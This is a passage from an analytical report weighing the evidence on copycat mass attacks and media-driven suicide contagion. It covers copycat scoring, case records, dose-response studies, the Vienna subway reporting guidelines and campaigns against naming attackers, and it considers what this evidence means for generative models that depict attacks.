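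It is harder to establish that an earlier attack affected the decision to kill. The journal of a young man who attacked a high school in Hillsborough, North Carolina, in 2006 comes closer to showing this than most evidence. He was obsessed with Columbine and planned to kill himself on its anniversary. After his father stopped him, he concluded that God wanted him to commit a similar massacre instead. He then visited Columbine, bought a coat like the one an attacker had worn, and called his plan "Operation Columbine".

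The coat shows only that Columbine shaped the form of the attack. The change from suicide to massacre matters more, because the journal suggests that Columbine gave him a reason to kill other people. But he was already suicidal and had filled a notebook with details of many other killers. If he had never heard of Columbine, he might have killed only himself or fixed on a different massacre.

A related theory is that each attack makes the next one easier for someone who would otherwise have held back. The criminologist Adam Lankford tested this on two attacks that occurred days apart. According to the University of Alabama, the earlier attacker had more psychological problems and violence in his past, while the later one seemed more influenced by violent role models. That fits the theory, but the two men also had a lot in common, and a single pair can't establish a general pattern.

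### Surette's score for copycat crimes

Journalists usually decide which crimes count as copycats, often because two crimes look alike. Surette (2015) describes a more systematic method that scores a suspected copycat crime on seven factors, including whether the offender saw the depiction before the crime, whether the crime matches its themes or a specific scene, whether the offender watched it repeatedly, and what the offender and other people said about it. If the depiction did not come first, the crime does not count as a copycat.

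A crime can earn up to nine points if the offender was available to comment and up to seven if not. Dividing the points by the maximum gives a score between 0 and 1. Surette calls a crime a substantiated copycat at 0.66 or above, a possible one from 0.34 to 0.65, and unsubstantiated below that. The score is not a probability, and a real copycat crime could score zero if nobody recorded the relevant facts.

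He tried the method on 53 crimes that people had blamed on films. Slightly fewer than 40% were substantiated as copycat crimes, and about a quarter had too little evidence. The Last Word on Nothing's *Nobody Knows What Makes Something a Copycat Crime* gives the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing as an example. The bomber had watched a film four times beforehand and later expressed attitudes like those of its main characters, but he copied no particular scene and never mentioned the film in his testimony. The bombing scored two points out of nine, or 0.22.

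The same article criticises Surette's five-year limit between seeing a depiction and committing the crime as arbitrary. The limit could matter for mass attacks. Shortly after Columbine, the Virginia Tech attacker, then a schoolboy, wrote about repeating it, and he attacked eight years later. He would fall outside the limit unless he had gone back to the material in the meantime.

A more serious problem is that most of the factors give points for resemblance and interest. A man who is already planning a shooting may watch a film about one repeatedly and borrow a scene from it. He would get a high score even if he would have killed the same people without the film. Mohiyeddini also points out that researchers can't use similarity to classify a crime as a copycat crime and then cite that similarity as a finding.

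### What prisoners say they copied

Surette has also asked offenders directly. *Estimating The Prevalence of Copycat Crime* combined ten estimates from 50 years of surveys, covering just under 1,500 people, and found that about one in four reported having committed or attempted a copycat crime. The estimates varied considerably between studies. In *Self-reported copycat crime among a population of serious and violent juvenile offenders*, about a quarter of the juveniles reported having attempted one.

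These figures do not mean that the media caused a quarter of offenders to commit crimes. A&E Crime + Investigation describes a survey of 574 prisoners in which 22% admitted to a copycat crime, but only one in five of those crimes was violent. That suggests about 25 violent copycats, or 4% of the prisoners. Copycats of all kinds typically imitated a real crime, often one committed by someone they knew. Surveys like this also rely on people's memory of why they did something, and a prisoner may prefer to blame a film or a relative.

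The University of Central Florida quotes Surette describing the typical case as a young man in a high-risk situation who is already inclined to commit a crime and sees something in the media that "crystallizes it for him". His earlier *Estimating the Magnitude and Mechanisms of Copycat Crime* (1990) found that the typical copycat was a career criminal who stole property, and that the media influenced techniques more than motives. The finding about techniques fits his later description of the media as a rudder.

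This conclusion may not apply to massacres. Many people want money, so thieves often lack a technique rather than a motive, but few people have a motive for a massacre. Surette therefore expects copycat crime to be less common in violence that expresses anger or despair. But the mass killers in Langman's study seem to have taken little technique from their role models and a great deal of companionship, admiration or justification. Those could influence whether someone attacks, so the surveys of prisoners are not good evidence that depictions of massacres affect only how someone attacks.

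### Why planners study earlier attacks anyway

Someone thinking about a massacre has reason to read about earlier ones, whether for practical information or to feel that other people have shared his anger. We should therefore expect to find material about Columbine on attackers' computers even if it influenced none of them.

Suppose 1,000 young men are seriously considering an attack, and 800 of them have spent months reading about Columbine because the subject already preoccupies them. If 1% of the men attack whether or not they have read about it, eight of the ten attackers will be readers. If reading instead doubles the risk to 2%, there will be 18 attackers, 16 of them readers. Investigators would find material about Columbine on 80% of the attackers' computers if reading had no effect and on 89% if it doubled the risk. To tell these situations apart, researchers need data on the men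 who did not attack, and those men rarely appear in any record.

*New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters* (Dolan, 2025) describes the most careful study of resemblance between attackers and their role models. Lankford and his colleague Jason Silva collected 205 cases from 1966 to 2022 with evidence that a public shooter had a particular role model. To estimate how much resemblance chance would produce, they ran 2,000 simulations that paired the copycats with random attackers from a set of 857.

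Copycats and their role models were nearly three times as likely as randomly paired attackers to have attacked the same type of place. They also tended to be of a similar age and the same race. In 98% of the copycat pairs, both attackers were of the same sex, but if 96% of attackers are men, this would also be true of about 92% of random pairs.

The similarities are too strong to be chance, but selection could produce many of them. A student who hates his school is more likely than other students both to take an interest in school attackers and to attack a school. People also choose role models who resemble them, so a resemblance in age or race is not evidence that the role model influenced what the attacker did.

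On average, the copycats killed ten fewer people than the attackers they copied, and Dolan suggests that attacks may lose intensity as people copy them. A simpler explanation is that people hear most about unusually deadly attacks. If would-be attackers copy those, most of them will kill fewer people than the original attackers did, even if copying has no effect on the death toll.

Writers draw opposite conclusions from case records. Lankford told Dolan that some mass shooters are copying a role model instead of attacking for their own reasons. Follman says news coverage of shooters does not cause a person to commit violence. The records don't support either claim, because they include almost nobody who shared the attackers' interest but did not attack.

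### The television episode that did not exist

The trial of Andrea Yates in Texas, described earlier, shows how persuasive a resemblance can be. The witness who described the non-existent *Law & Order* episode was the prosecution's only mental health expert and had been a consultant for the programme. The testimony seemed to explain both how Yates had killed her five children in June 2001 and how she planned to avoid punishment. The appeals court reversed the conviction because the false testimony was material to the only expert opinion supporting the prosecution's case.

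Yates's medical history offered a better explanation. She had been in hospital several times for psychotic depression since 1999, and had come to believe that Satan was inside her and that her children's salvation depended on what she did. A defence expert reported that she had also seen personal messages from Satan in two feature films. Mohiyeddini accepts that the films may have become part of her delusions. But neither film showed the act she committed, and nothing specific about it could be traced to them, so any effect they had on her does not show that she copied the crime from them.

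Even researchers can repeat such false stories. Surette wrote in a 2022 book that the man who attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012 had taken on the role of the Joker, Batman's enemy. Follman explains that the story probably came from an eyewitness, and that New York's police commissioner then repeated it at a press conference. The district attorney who prosecuted the attacker said that investigators found nothing connecting the attack to Batman. The man had dyed his hair red, whereas the Joker's is green, because he thought it made him look attractive and brave after a woman rejected him. He did own a Batman mask, but investigators concluded that he had bought it after choosing the cinema for tactical reasons.

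### Better evidence of influence

Mohiyeddini proposes looking for a change that can be dated to after the person saw a depiction. This may be acquisition, in which a distinctive idea that was absent before appears in their plans, or activation, in which they already had the idea but start searching, rehearsing or planning much more. Researchers should also compare the crime with other publicised crimes, which it might resemble just as closely.

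A case from Ottawa in 1975 shows how hard it is to establish copying. In April a teenager wrote out a plan in his diary that did not mention his school. In May another student attacked a school elsewhere in Ontario, and in October the teenager attacked his own. A book about him infers that he got the idea from the news. That may well be right, but Langman notes that there is no solid evidence for it. Nobody has shown that the teenager read about the May attack, and he could have left thoughts about his school out of the April entry.

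A copied mistake would be especially good evidence of copying. In 2013, a student went bowling before attacking his school in Centennial, Colorado. According to a widespread but false story, the Columbine attackers went bowling on the morning of their attack. If the student was imitating them, he must have got the idea from the media or from people repeating the story. But bowling is a common pastime, so this may be a coincidence.

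Attackers' own accounts can provide information that no outsider has. A teenager who attacked a school in Oregon in 2007 told investigators that he had watched a documentary about Columbine and thought of his own attack shortly afterwards. His statement is direct evidence about his decision to attack, which makes it more convincing than a similarity in clothing.

Such accounts can also be unreliable. A boy who attacked a school in Conyers, Georgia, a month after Columbine said afterwards that he had just got the idea from that attack, but he had written beforehand that he had been planning it for years. Both accounts could be partly true if Columbine turned an old fantasy into a plan, but one could also be an excuse or a boast. Other attackers deny any influence. A student who attacked a school in East Greenbush, New York, in 2004 had left a note saying that he had watched the documentary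 *Bowling for Columbine*, but he later called it ridiculous to say he was trying to repeat the massacre.

Despite these problems, the cases make it hard to believe that earlier attacks never influence anyone's decision to attack. They are also compatible with the population studies, which find weak or no effects. Suppose that five of the 20 school shootings modelled on Columbine would not have happened without it. The United States would then have had 41 such shootings in two decades instead of 46, a rate ratio of 1.12. Chance could easily move the count by a dozen in either direction, so national statistics would not reveal the five extra shootings.

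Long delays make copycat attacks even harder to detect. Lankford and Silva found that nearly 80% of copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, with an average delay of almost eight years. Studies that look for extra attacks within a few weeks would miss nearly all of these. But Langman found five young people who attacked within two months of an incident they had mentioned, with little research or planning. They were all 14 or 15, younger than most mass shooters, so quick imitation may be mainly a risk among young teenagers.

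### Attackers who want to be famous

Some attackers are interested in earlier ones because of the attention those earlier attackers received. Before attacking a college in Roseburg, Oregon, in 2015, a man wrote about a recent killer in Roanoke, Virginia, who had filmed himself shooting two former colleagues. The Roseburg attacker observed that someone nobody had known was now known by everyone.

Lankford and Madfis report in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* that many mass shooters have openly said they wanted fame, and that those who seek it kill and wound significantly more people than other active shooters. Some try to kill as many people as possible to compete for attention. This finding is consistent with copycats killing fewer people than the attackers they copy, because Lankford and Madfis compared fame-seekers with other shooters, not with the notorious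 attackers the fame-seekers admired. Part of the difference may also arise because investigators look hardest for a motive after the deadliest attacks, and so are more likely to find evidence of fame-seeking there.

A depiction could encourage a fame-seeker even if he copied nothing from it. After seeing a clip that celebrates an earlier attacker, he might expect people to make clips about him too. But an admiring clip that circulates among a few hundred fans offers much less fame than national news coverage. The Roseburg attacker wrote about a face on every screen, and the Aurora attacker, when he learned of the false Joker story, said that at least people remembered him for something.

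### Which materials attackers used

Many attackers used factual material. A man who attacked a school in Greenwood, South Carolina, in 1988 had read a magazine article about an earlier attacker every day for months. A boy who attacked a school in Reno, Nevada, in 2006 had read the Columbine attackers' journals. The man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012 had hundreds of documents, images and videos about Columbine, including what seemed to be a complete copy of the investigation. At least two attackers owned Langman's book about the psychology of school shooters.

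Other attackers used original footage. The Buffalo attacker wrote that a short clip of the Christchurch broadcast led him to the full video and the written statement. A generated video from an attacker's viewpoint could look much like that clip, but it would not show real killings, and the fact that the killings were real may be part of what attracts such viewers. Refusing to generate the video would also leave the original in circulation.

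Drama and music also appear in the records. The Hillsborough attacker learned how to make a weapon from a film about Columbine, and several attackers cited *Natural Born Killers*, a fictional film about a murderous couple. Petrova (2026) describes a small study of offenders who imitated fiction. Some borrowed a technique, and others adopted a character's identity. A generated scene could lead to either kind of imitation, although a rule against giving instructions would cover how to make the weapon.

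Fan material is the closest older equivalent to a generated clip that glorifies an attack. Moonshot's *The valorization of mass shootings online* (2023) analysed Google searches about mass shootings in five American states. About 84% showed only a general interest, and on average three searches a month, out of roughly 30,000, expressed a wish to cause harm. Among people with a more developed interest, the most popular video searches were for an amateur film made by the Columbine attackers. The second most popular were for montages of real and dramatised footage from Columbine, set to a pop song about a school shooter. A generative model could make something like these montages, but not an authentic film by the attackers.

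Two users of one forum about mass shootings later carried out mass shootings, and a third killed a relative but surrendered before carrying out a planned attack. Moonshot does not say how many users never hurt anyone, and notes that researchers have not yet established a link between taking part in such discussions and committing an attack.

The Sandy Hook attacker had used a different forum, which began as a discussion of a video game about Columbine and grew into a wider discussion of mass murderers. The game depicts a real attack, which is the kind of content that concerns developers of generative models. But Langman thinks the forum mattered because it gave an isolated young man a group in which admiring killers seemed normal. If he is right, a depiction may do more harm by bringing together people who admire killers than by showing any one of them how to attack.

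## Amount, detail and audience: is there a dose-response relation?

Case records cannot separate influence from selection, so researchers can also check for a dose-response relation, in which the outcome increases with exposure. Finding one would make coincidence less likely. For example, a hot summer might raise violence in the month of a notorious attack, but there is no obvious reason it would raise violence most where people saw the most coverage.

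A dose-response relation does not by itself show that coverage or footage causes imitation. Newspapers give the most space to deaths their readers already care about, so a larger rise in deaths after heavier coverage may come from grief or the dead person's fame. Similarly, people most drawn to violence will probably own the most clips, which can link exposure to violence even if the clips have no effect. Differences in dose are evidence of cause only if they arise for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

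"Dose" can mean the number of items in circulation, how prominently the media display them, how detailed or vivid they are, or how often one person looks at them. A newspaper's tenth article about a massacre adds to the number of items, while a man who watches one clip fifty times adds only to his own viewing. Most of the research is about number and prominence, but the concern about generative models is mainly about vividness and repeated viewing.

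### Counting articles

Pirkis and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of newspapers and consider it evident that the more coverage a suicide gets, the more suicides follow. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated the effect of general reporting about suicide and found almost no effect. In their five better studies, which typically looked only one day ahead, each additional article about suicide was associated with a rate ratio of 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008).

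The 0.2% increase is for a single article. If every article multiplies suicides by the same factor, 100 articles would increase them by 22% (1.002^100 ≈ 1.22). The interval for 100 articles runs from a 26% decrease to a 122% increase. Adding four weaker studies narrows it to between a 10% decrease and a 65% increase, so a large effect is still possible.

The estimate doesn't contradict the 13% rise after celebrity suicides either. At 1.002 per article, about 61 articles would produce a rise of that size, and a film star's death easily generates that many. (The comparison is loose, because the celebrity studies followed people for about a month.)

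The per-article figure also averages over different kinds of articles. Suppose half of all articles raise suicides by 1% each and the other half, about people who recovered, lower them by 0.6% each. The average is again about 1.002, although both kinds of article affect suicides. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that the studies used broad search terms and that none graded articles against the guidelines for reporting suicide.

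The Tokyo hospital study of routine newspaper reports has a similar limitation. Emura and colleagues found that admissions after suicide attempts averaged 3.01 in the week before a report and 3.37 in the week after, a rise of 12%. The reports were restrained, and the researchers judged that none glorified suicide, so if the rise is real, even sober coverage has some effect.

However, the newspapers reported nearly two new suicides a week. The week after one report therefore usually overlapped with the week before another, and the same patient could count in many of the 1,205 comparisons. This makes the result look more certain than it is. The study also left out follow-up articles, so it couldn't test whether a longer run of coverage led to more admissions. The number of newspapers that reported each incident could have served as a rough measure of dose, since about 44% of incidents appeared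 in more than one of the four, but the analysis compared methods and types of people instead.

### Eighty years of Austrian newspapers

A single day or week may be too short to show a slow effect. Mestas and Arendt (2023), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, examined 14,638 articles about suicide that Austrian newspapers printed between 1819 and 1899. Coders scored each article for prominence and for details about the method, the place and the person who died. The researchers combined these scores with the number of articles into one yearly measure. That measure rose fastest around 1867. The suicide rate, which went from about 4 to 19 per 100,000 over the period, rose fastest around 1872.

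The order of events fits the idea that coverage contributed to the rise, but in those decades Austrians also moved to cities, worked in factories and became less religious, and any of these changes could have raised the suicide rate. The researchers adjusted for consumer prices and for several measures of political and civil freedom, but not for urbanisation or religious belief.

The main statistical test also used a smooth curve fitted to the yearly scores, because few articles survived from the early decades. It could therefore show that suicides rose fastest in roughly the period when coverage was getting worse, but not that they rose after particular years of heavy coverage. A further test found that coverage and suicides each influenced the other, which is unsurprising because newspapers have more suicides to report when more people kill themselves. An earlier Austrian study, *Reporting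 on suicide between 1819 and 1944*, found that the amount of coverage predicted the next year's suicide rate, but not vice versa.

The 2023 study merged amount and detail into one score, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. Its most useful contribution here is probably the distinction Mestas and Arendt draw between a "drench", which is a famous death, and a "drip", which is the many short reports about unknown people. They suggest that both add up over the years. Many generated clips, each with a small audience, would be a drip, and the evidence that drips matter is much weaker than the evidence about celebrity deaths.

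### The same death with more or less coverage

In an early comparison by prominence, Phillips divided 35 suicide stories from the front page of the *New York Times* into five groups by the number of days each also spent on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, then the country's most popular daily. The more days a story ran there, the more suicides rose, and chance would put the five groups in that order once in 120 tries. Suicides rose by an average of 22 after stories that did not appear on the *Daily News* front page, and by 51 after those that did.

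Fame could explain this, because a death that stays on the front page for four days is usually one that people care about more. Comparing different places after the same death reduces this problem. Phillips found four stories that made the front pages in New York but not that of the *Chicago Tribune*. Each time, suicides rose more in the New York area than in the country as a whole. With only four stories, this would happen by chance about one time in 16.

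He also found that British suicides fell by an average of 2.7% when the *Daily Mirror* left an American front-page story off its own front page, and rose by 13.5% after the two stories it did put there. Two stories are a very small sample, and the *Mirror* presumably chose them because they interested British readers.

A better test came from Austria, where in October 1990 a leading tabloid gave dramatic coverage to the suicide of the owner of a famous Viennese hotel. In *A Dose-Response Relationship of Imitational Suicides With Newspaper Distribution*, Etzersdorfer compared regions where the tabloid sold well with regions where it sold less. Differences in its distribution accounted for nearly 40% of the variation in how suicides by the same method changed, and there was no such association in a control period. The man was equally famous in every region, so fame alone does not explain the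 pattern. But Austria has only nine provinces, and with nine data points, the 95% interval for a correlation of this strength runs from just below zero to about 0.9.

Television gives a larger sample. In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and Carstensen studied 38 stories on American national television. They counted 1,666 teenage suicides from the day of each broadcast to a week later, when 1,555 were expected. The rise was larger when more networks carried the story. Here too, more networks probably carried the stories that mattered most to the public, so the amount of coverage may not explain the larger rise.

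Phillips found the same gradient in car crashes, where it is much harder to believe. In *Suicide, Motor Vehicle Fatalities, and the Mass Media*, he reported that crash deaths rose by 31% three days after a publicised suicide, and rose more when the publicity was greater. For disguised suicides to explain this, a great many drivers would have had to crash on purpose. A dose-response relation is not enough to make such an implausible result credible, though it would add support to a plausible one.

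There is fairly good evidence that heavier coverage of a particular suicide leads to more deaths. The evidence is better for prominence and reach than for the number of articles, and it comes from mass media that reached a large part of the population at once.

### Do bigger attacks trigger more attacks?

If publicity makes attacks contagious, the attacks with the most publicity should trigger the most others. As we saw, Towers and colleagues estimated almost the same number of further events for mass killings (0.30) as for shootings with three or fewer deaths (0.28), although only the mass killings showed statistically significant clustering.

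One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is tiny. Here the difference is 0.02, with a range of about −0.36 to 0.40 by a rough calculation from the two confidence intervals. The data are consistent with mass killings being much more contagious than smaller shootings, equally contagious, or much less contagious.

In Boyd and Molyneux's model, the number of later shootings that a shooting triggers can depend on how many people it killed or injured. The table shows their estimates for each shooting, with the number of victims in brackets.

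| Catalogue | Fewest victims | Second group | Third group | Most victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 0.69 (up to 4) | 1.44 (5) | 0.97 (6–8) | 0.59 (9 or more) |
| Stanford | 0.92 (up to 4) | 1.38 (5) | 0.41 (6–7) | 0.13 (8 or more) |
| Gun Violence Archive | 0.58 (4) | 0.87 (5) | 0.72 (6–9) | 0.13 (10 or more) |
| *Mother Jones* | 1.23 (up to 6) | 0.19 (7–10) | 0.00 (11–17) | 0.29 (18 or more) |

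In every catalogue, the shootings with the most victims triggered fewer further shootings than those with the fewest victims. In the paper's figures for the Brady catalogue, the number triggered peaks at five victims and then falls, although the paper's discussion describes that catalogue as an exception in which larger shootings triggered more.

These results don't show that notoriety prevents attacks. The estimates are very uncertain, and the model's constant background rate probably inflates triggering in general, as noted earlier. The model also attributes later shootings to earlier ones regardless of their kind. If each notorious massacre led to 0.05 more massacres, the effect would be undetectable among the 2,669 shootings in the Gun Violence Archive, most of which have nothing to do with massacres. The number of victims is also a poor measure of publicity, because a father who kills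 six relatives at home may get less attention than a stranger who kills three people in a school.

These studies therefore provide no good evidence of a dose-response relation for mass killings, but they are too weak to rule one out. The case records do fit such a relation, since attackers copy Columbine, one of the most publicised attacks, far more than obscure ones. But someone who has already decided to attack can only copy an attack he has heard of, so publicity would influence which one he copies even if it had no effect on whether he attacks.

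### Thresholds and saturation

The effect of coverage may not increase steadily with the amount. There may be a threshold below which coverage has no effect, and a ceiling above which more coverage adds nothing. In *The Impact of Hyper Media Coverage on Suicide*, Gundlach and Stack found both in New York between 1910 and 1920. They estimate that the city press's spectacular coverage of ordinary people's suicides in 1913 and 1914 led to 89 additional deaths.

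The effect of coverage must have a ceiling. If each article multiplied suicides by 1.002, 1,000 articles would multiply them by more than seven, and 10,000 would multiply them by hundreds of millions. Yet suicides in the United States rose by about a tenth after Robin Williams's death, which surely produced thousands of articles. The same reasoning applies to attacks, as the San Bernardino example showed. If coverage does lead to attacks, its effect must level off well before coverage of them dominates the evening news.

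A developer needs to know how much one more depiction adds to the risk, given everything that already exists. Suppose publicity about a massacre raises the risk of another by 10%, and nearly all of that increase comes from the first week of news. The total increase is large enough to worry about, but an image generated ten years later would add almost nothing. We therefore can't assume that a strong finding about news coverage applies to such an image.

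The argument that a generated clip adds little to existing coverage is weaker for obscure attacks. If a killing received two local news reports, a generated clip with a million views would account for most of the public's exposure to it. Even when an attack has been covered across a whole country, a particular 14-year-old may never have heard of it, though one who wants to know more can find plenty of material within minutes.

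An image that only its maker sees adds nothing to the public's exposure, and it would not count as coverage in any of the suicide studies above. The maker is exposed to it, but he already knows about the attack and has decided what the image should show, so he is unlikely to learn much from it. If the image changes him, it would have to do so in another way, such as by making a fantasy more vivid or letting him rehearse it repeatedly.

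There is very little evidence about repeated private viewing. The Greenwood attacker reread a magazine article every day, which might have strengthened his intention or only reflected it. The closest evidence to a measured dose for individuals is the pooled studies of violent games, in which young people who played more became very slightly more aggressive. Those studies measured fights, and the players mostly used commercial games about invented violence. Someone who generates hundreds of pictures of one massacre is in a different situation, and treating his requests as a warning sign may do more good than refusing them.

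### Which features of a depiction matter

The evidence of an effect is strongest for reporting the method, since suicides by a celebrity's method rose by 30% when the media reported it. *Influences of the media on suicide*, an editorial in the *BMJ*, says the media's influence seems most likely when a story specifies the method, especially in detail, or is told dramatically. But the pooled analysis behind the 30% figure did not compare brief mentions of the method with detailed descriptions, so it supports leaving the method out more clearly than it supports any particular limit on detail.

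Copying the reported method also can't be the whole explanation, because two thirds of the patients in the Tokyo study had used a method that almost never appeared in the newspaper reports. For attacks, tactics are the equivalent of method.

An admired model is the next best supported feature, because the rise was larger after the suicides of entertainers (17%) than after those of other celebrities (8%). But the difference may come from fame instead of admiration. Studies of a single celebrity, often an entertainer, also found a 17% rise, while studies of several found 8%, and researchers tend to write a whole paper about one death when that person was exceptionally famous. Phillips and Carstensen also found that teenage suicides rose as much after general features about suicide as after news of a particular death, which suggests that a model is not always necessary.

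The idea that admiration contributes to imitation gets some support from studies of reports about people whom readers are unlikely to admire. *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2009) examined 179 suicides that Austrian newspapers had reported by name. Emura and colleagues list it among three studies that linked reports with negative connotations, such as murder-suicides, to falls in suicides. Emura and colleagues found no such fall in Tokyo, perhaps because the reporting there was so restrained, or because people in Japan view some murder-suicides within families more leniently.

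The evidence about glamour is more indirect. Stories that stress the ugliness of suicide seem less likely to prompt imitation, and *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorified the Klan, preceded a rise in lynchings. But no study has given people flattering and unflattering accounts of the same attack and then tracked their behavior. The Austrian coders scored prominence and detail, not glamour, and the Tokyo newspapers printed no glamorous stories to compare. It is reasonable to treat a glorifying depiction of an attack as riskier than a neutral one, but this is partly an inference from research on suicide.

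Realism, interactivity and the attacker's viewpoint seem to be the most alarming features of generated content, but the case against them rests almost entirely on assumption. Phillips found his rises after newspaper stories, so an effect evidently doesn't require moving pictures, though a lifelike video might affect some viewers more than a paragraph would. The studies of violent games did not compare playing through a killing with watching the same killing. The Christchurch broadcast showed the attacker's viewpoint, but it was also real, recent and tied to an ideology, so any effect of viewpoint is hard to isolate. The men who later cited the broadcast copied the attacker's written statement more consistently than his video.

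Researchers could test the effects of realism and viewpoint without waiting for attacks. They could randomly assign adult volunteers to see a realistic or a stylised version of the same invented attack, from the attacker's position or a bystander's, and measure how much the volunteers sympathised with the attacker and whether they wanted to see more. The results would show whether realism and viewpoint affect these responses, but not who might commit a massacre.

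## Does holding back depictions reduce imitation?

Researchers can also study imitation by checking whether fewer people copied an act in places where the media stopped showing it. This is close to what a developer needs to know, because a refusal also withholds a depiction. The best-known example is from Vienna.

### The Vienna subway

Suicides on the Vienna subway rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for journalists and began talks with the press. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) states that the talks ended in an agreement not to report suicides.

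*Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) reports that nine people killed themselves on the subway and ten attempted to in the first half of 1987. In the second half, two people died and one made an attempt. Sonneck and colleagues report that suicides stayed at the lower level for five years.

If the 22 incidents had been equally likely to happen in either half of the year, a split as uneven as 19 to 3 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But the association acted because the numbers were unusually high, and unusually high numbers tend to fall whatever anyone does. *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* reports 185 suicides and 107 attempts between 1979 and 2009, an average of about five incidents per half-year. The 19 incidents in the first half of 1987 were about four times that average, so some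 fall was likely. Still, the numbers had been climbing for three years, and a chance rise would rarely last that long, end within months of a campaign and not recur for years.

The study had no comparison city. *News for life* adds that the original researchers did not analyse the news systematically, and relied on their own impression that coverage had improved. The 1994 paper also found no significant association between clusters of subway suicides and media reports, according to the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*. If reports were causing suicides, we would expect suicides to cluster after them. With so few deaths, the researchers could easily have missed a real association, but finding one would have been more direct evidence of imitation than the fall in suicides.

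Some people who did not die on the subway may have killed themselves elsewhere, so the national total matters too. A later analysis of Austrian suicides from 1946 to 2005 estimated 81 fewer a year after the guidelines (13 to 149). Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that the effect was clearest in regions where the press worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines.

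However, suicide was becoming less common in much of Europe. *Sex- and age-specific trends in mortality from suicide and undetermined death* cites research showing that rates in most European countries peaked between 1980 and 1984. *Did the introduction and increased prescribing of antidepressants lead to changes* (Amendola, Plöderl and Hengartner, 2020) reports that the male rate in Austria began to fall in 1984, three years before the guidelines. The female rate held steady until 1987 and then fell by 3.6% a year. Swiss rates had been falling since about 1980.

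Part of Austria's national decline therefore probably had other causes, and the effect of the 1987 guidelines is hard to separate statistically from a trend that turned in 1984. But a decline of a few per cent a year cannot explain an 84% drop on the subway. The guidelines probably reduced subway suicides, and they may have reduced the national total.

### Guidelines in other countries

Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after the release of reporting guidelines. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting and three measured suicides.

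After the guidelines, journalists changed some of what they wrote. Articles became more likely to leave out the method of suicide, with a ratio of 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53). If 45% of articles left it out before the guidelines, about 60% would do so afterwards. Articles also more often included accurate facts about suicide and its prevention (1.56) and more often avoided blaming a death on a single cause (1.16). There was no clear change in how prominently newspapers placed these stories, or in their use of photographs and video. Guidelines seem to have had the least influence on images, which are a large part of what people ask generative models for.

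The three studies of suicides gave a pooled rate ratio of 0.97 (0.84 to 1.11), which is consistent with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Scotti Requena and colleagues say they can't draw firm conclusions about deaths from so few studies. Of the three, the Austrian study found the largest fall. The pooled analysis compared the average Austrian rate in the 17 years before the guidelines with the average in the 18 years after, so that fall includes the effect of whatever else was lowering suicide rates in those decades. The other two studies were Canadian and found less benefit, perhaps because some Canadian journalists opposed the guidelines.

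Such data might not show an effect even if guidelines worked perfectly. Suppose a country has two heavily covered celebrity suicides a year, and each leads to a month with 13% more suicides than usual. Eliminating those increases would lower the annual total by about 2%, which is far too small a change for these three studies to detect. For the same reason, the studies can't establish that guidelines are harmless. Scotti Requena and colleagues think harm is unlikely. Their judgement is sensible, but it depends more on the content of the guidelines than on the death counts.

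The German study by Arendt and colleagues came closer to having a control group. In 2019 they offered 63 newsrooms online training in how to report suicide, and 22 took part. The number of stories across the German press that gave the method or place of a suicide fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But the newsrooms that took part improved no more than those that had declined, so it is doubtful that the training caused the fall.

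Participating newsrooms accounted for four of the 13 spikes in such stories before the training and four of the 19 afterwards. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but it used a test meant for matched pairs, and the spikes were not paired. In an ordinary comparison of the two proportions, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 40% of the time.

Arendt and colleagues also compared suicides in the five German states where local newsrooms took part with suicides in the other 11. They estimated that the training saved 17 lives in a year, although they describe the evidence as tentative. But 17 is the difference between the two regions in the twelfth month alone. Adding up all 12 months with the same figures gives about 42, but neither number is reliable because the estimated trends in the two regions are so uncertain.

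### Leaving out attackers' names

Campaigners have asked journalists to show similar restraint about mass killings. The parents of a man killed in the Aurora cinema attack founded No Notoriety, which asks the media to limit use of attackers' names and avoid amplifying their ideas. Lankford and Madfis propose that journalists withhold attackers' names and pictures but report everything else. Both proposals assume that some attackers want fame and that expecting less of it would deter them.

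Many newsrooms used to show attackers more prominently than their victims. Pacific Standard's *Does Naming the Shooter in the Media Lead to More Mass Violence?* describes a study of 4,934 newspaper photographs published after three American attacks. Per person, the newspapers pictured the attackers 16 times as often as the victims.

Newsrooms have since begun to name attackers less often, though unevenly. In *News media heeding call to limit naming perpetrators in mass shootings*, the journalism researcher Hrach counted how often American news reports named attackers in the week after shootings between 1999 and 2021. After adjusting for the number of deaths, Hrach found that naming began to decline in 2012. Iowa Public Radio's *NPR Standards Need More Clarity Around When To Name A Mass Shooter* (2021) also found that many newsrooms were naming suspects less often and less prominently, but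 deciding case by case and somewhat inconsistently.

After the Christchurch attack, most journalists withheld the attacker's name, but many readers saw it anyway because the stories that included it spread so widely. Columbia Journalism Review's *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting* examined 6,337 stories from 508 news sources in five countries. Only 14% of American publications and 30% of British ones named the attacker, and fewer than a fifth of all the stories did. But among the 98 stories shared more than 50,000 times on Facebook, 47% named him. The name may not have caused the sharing, since several of these stories came from large outlets such as the BBC and the *Daily Mail*, which would have had big audiences anyway. The most popular story of the week was a set of biographies of the victims, shared almost 1.4 million times.

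No study seems to have measured whether attacks became rarer as newsrooms named attackers less. Hrach says his research cannot determine whether the change makes mass shootings more or less likely. *Killing the Limelight*, a thesis on news coverage of mass shootings, calls the success of suicide guidelines a "proven template" for reporting on attacks. "Proven" is too strong even for suicide, because there is little evidence on deaths outside Austria. The thesis also has no data on later attacks.

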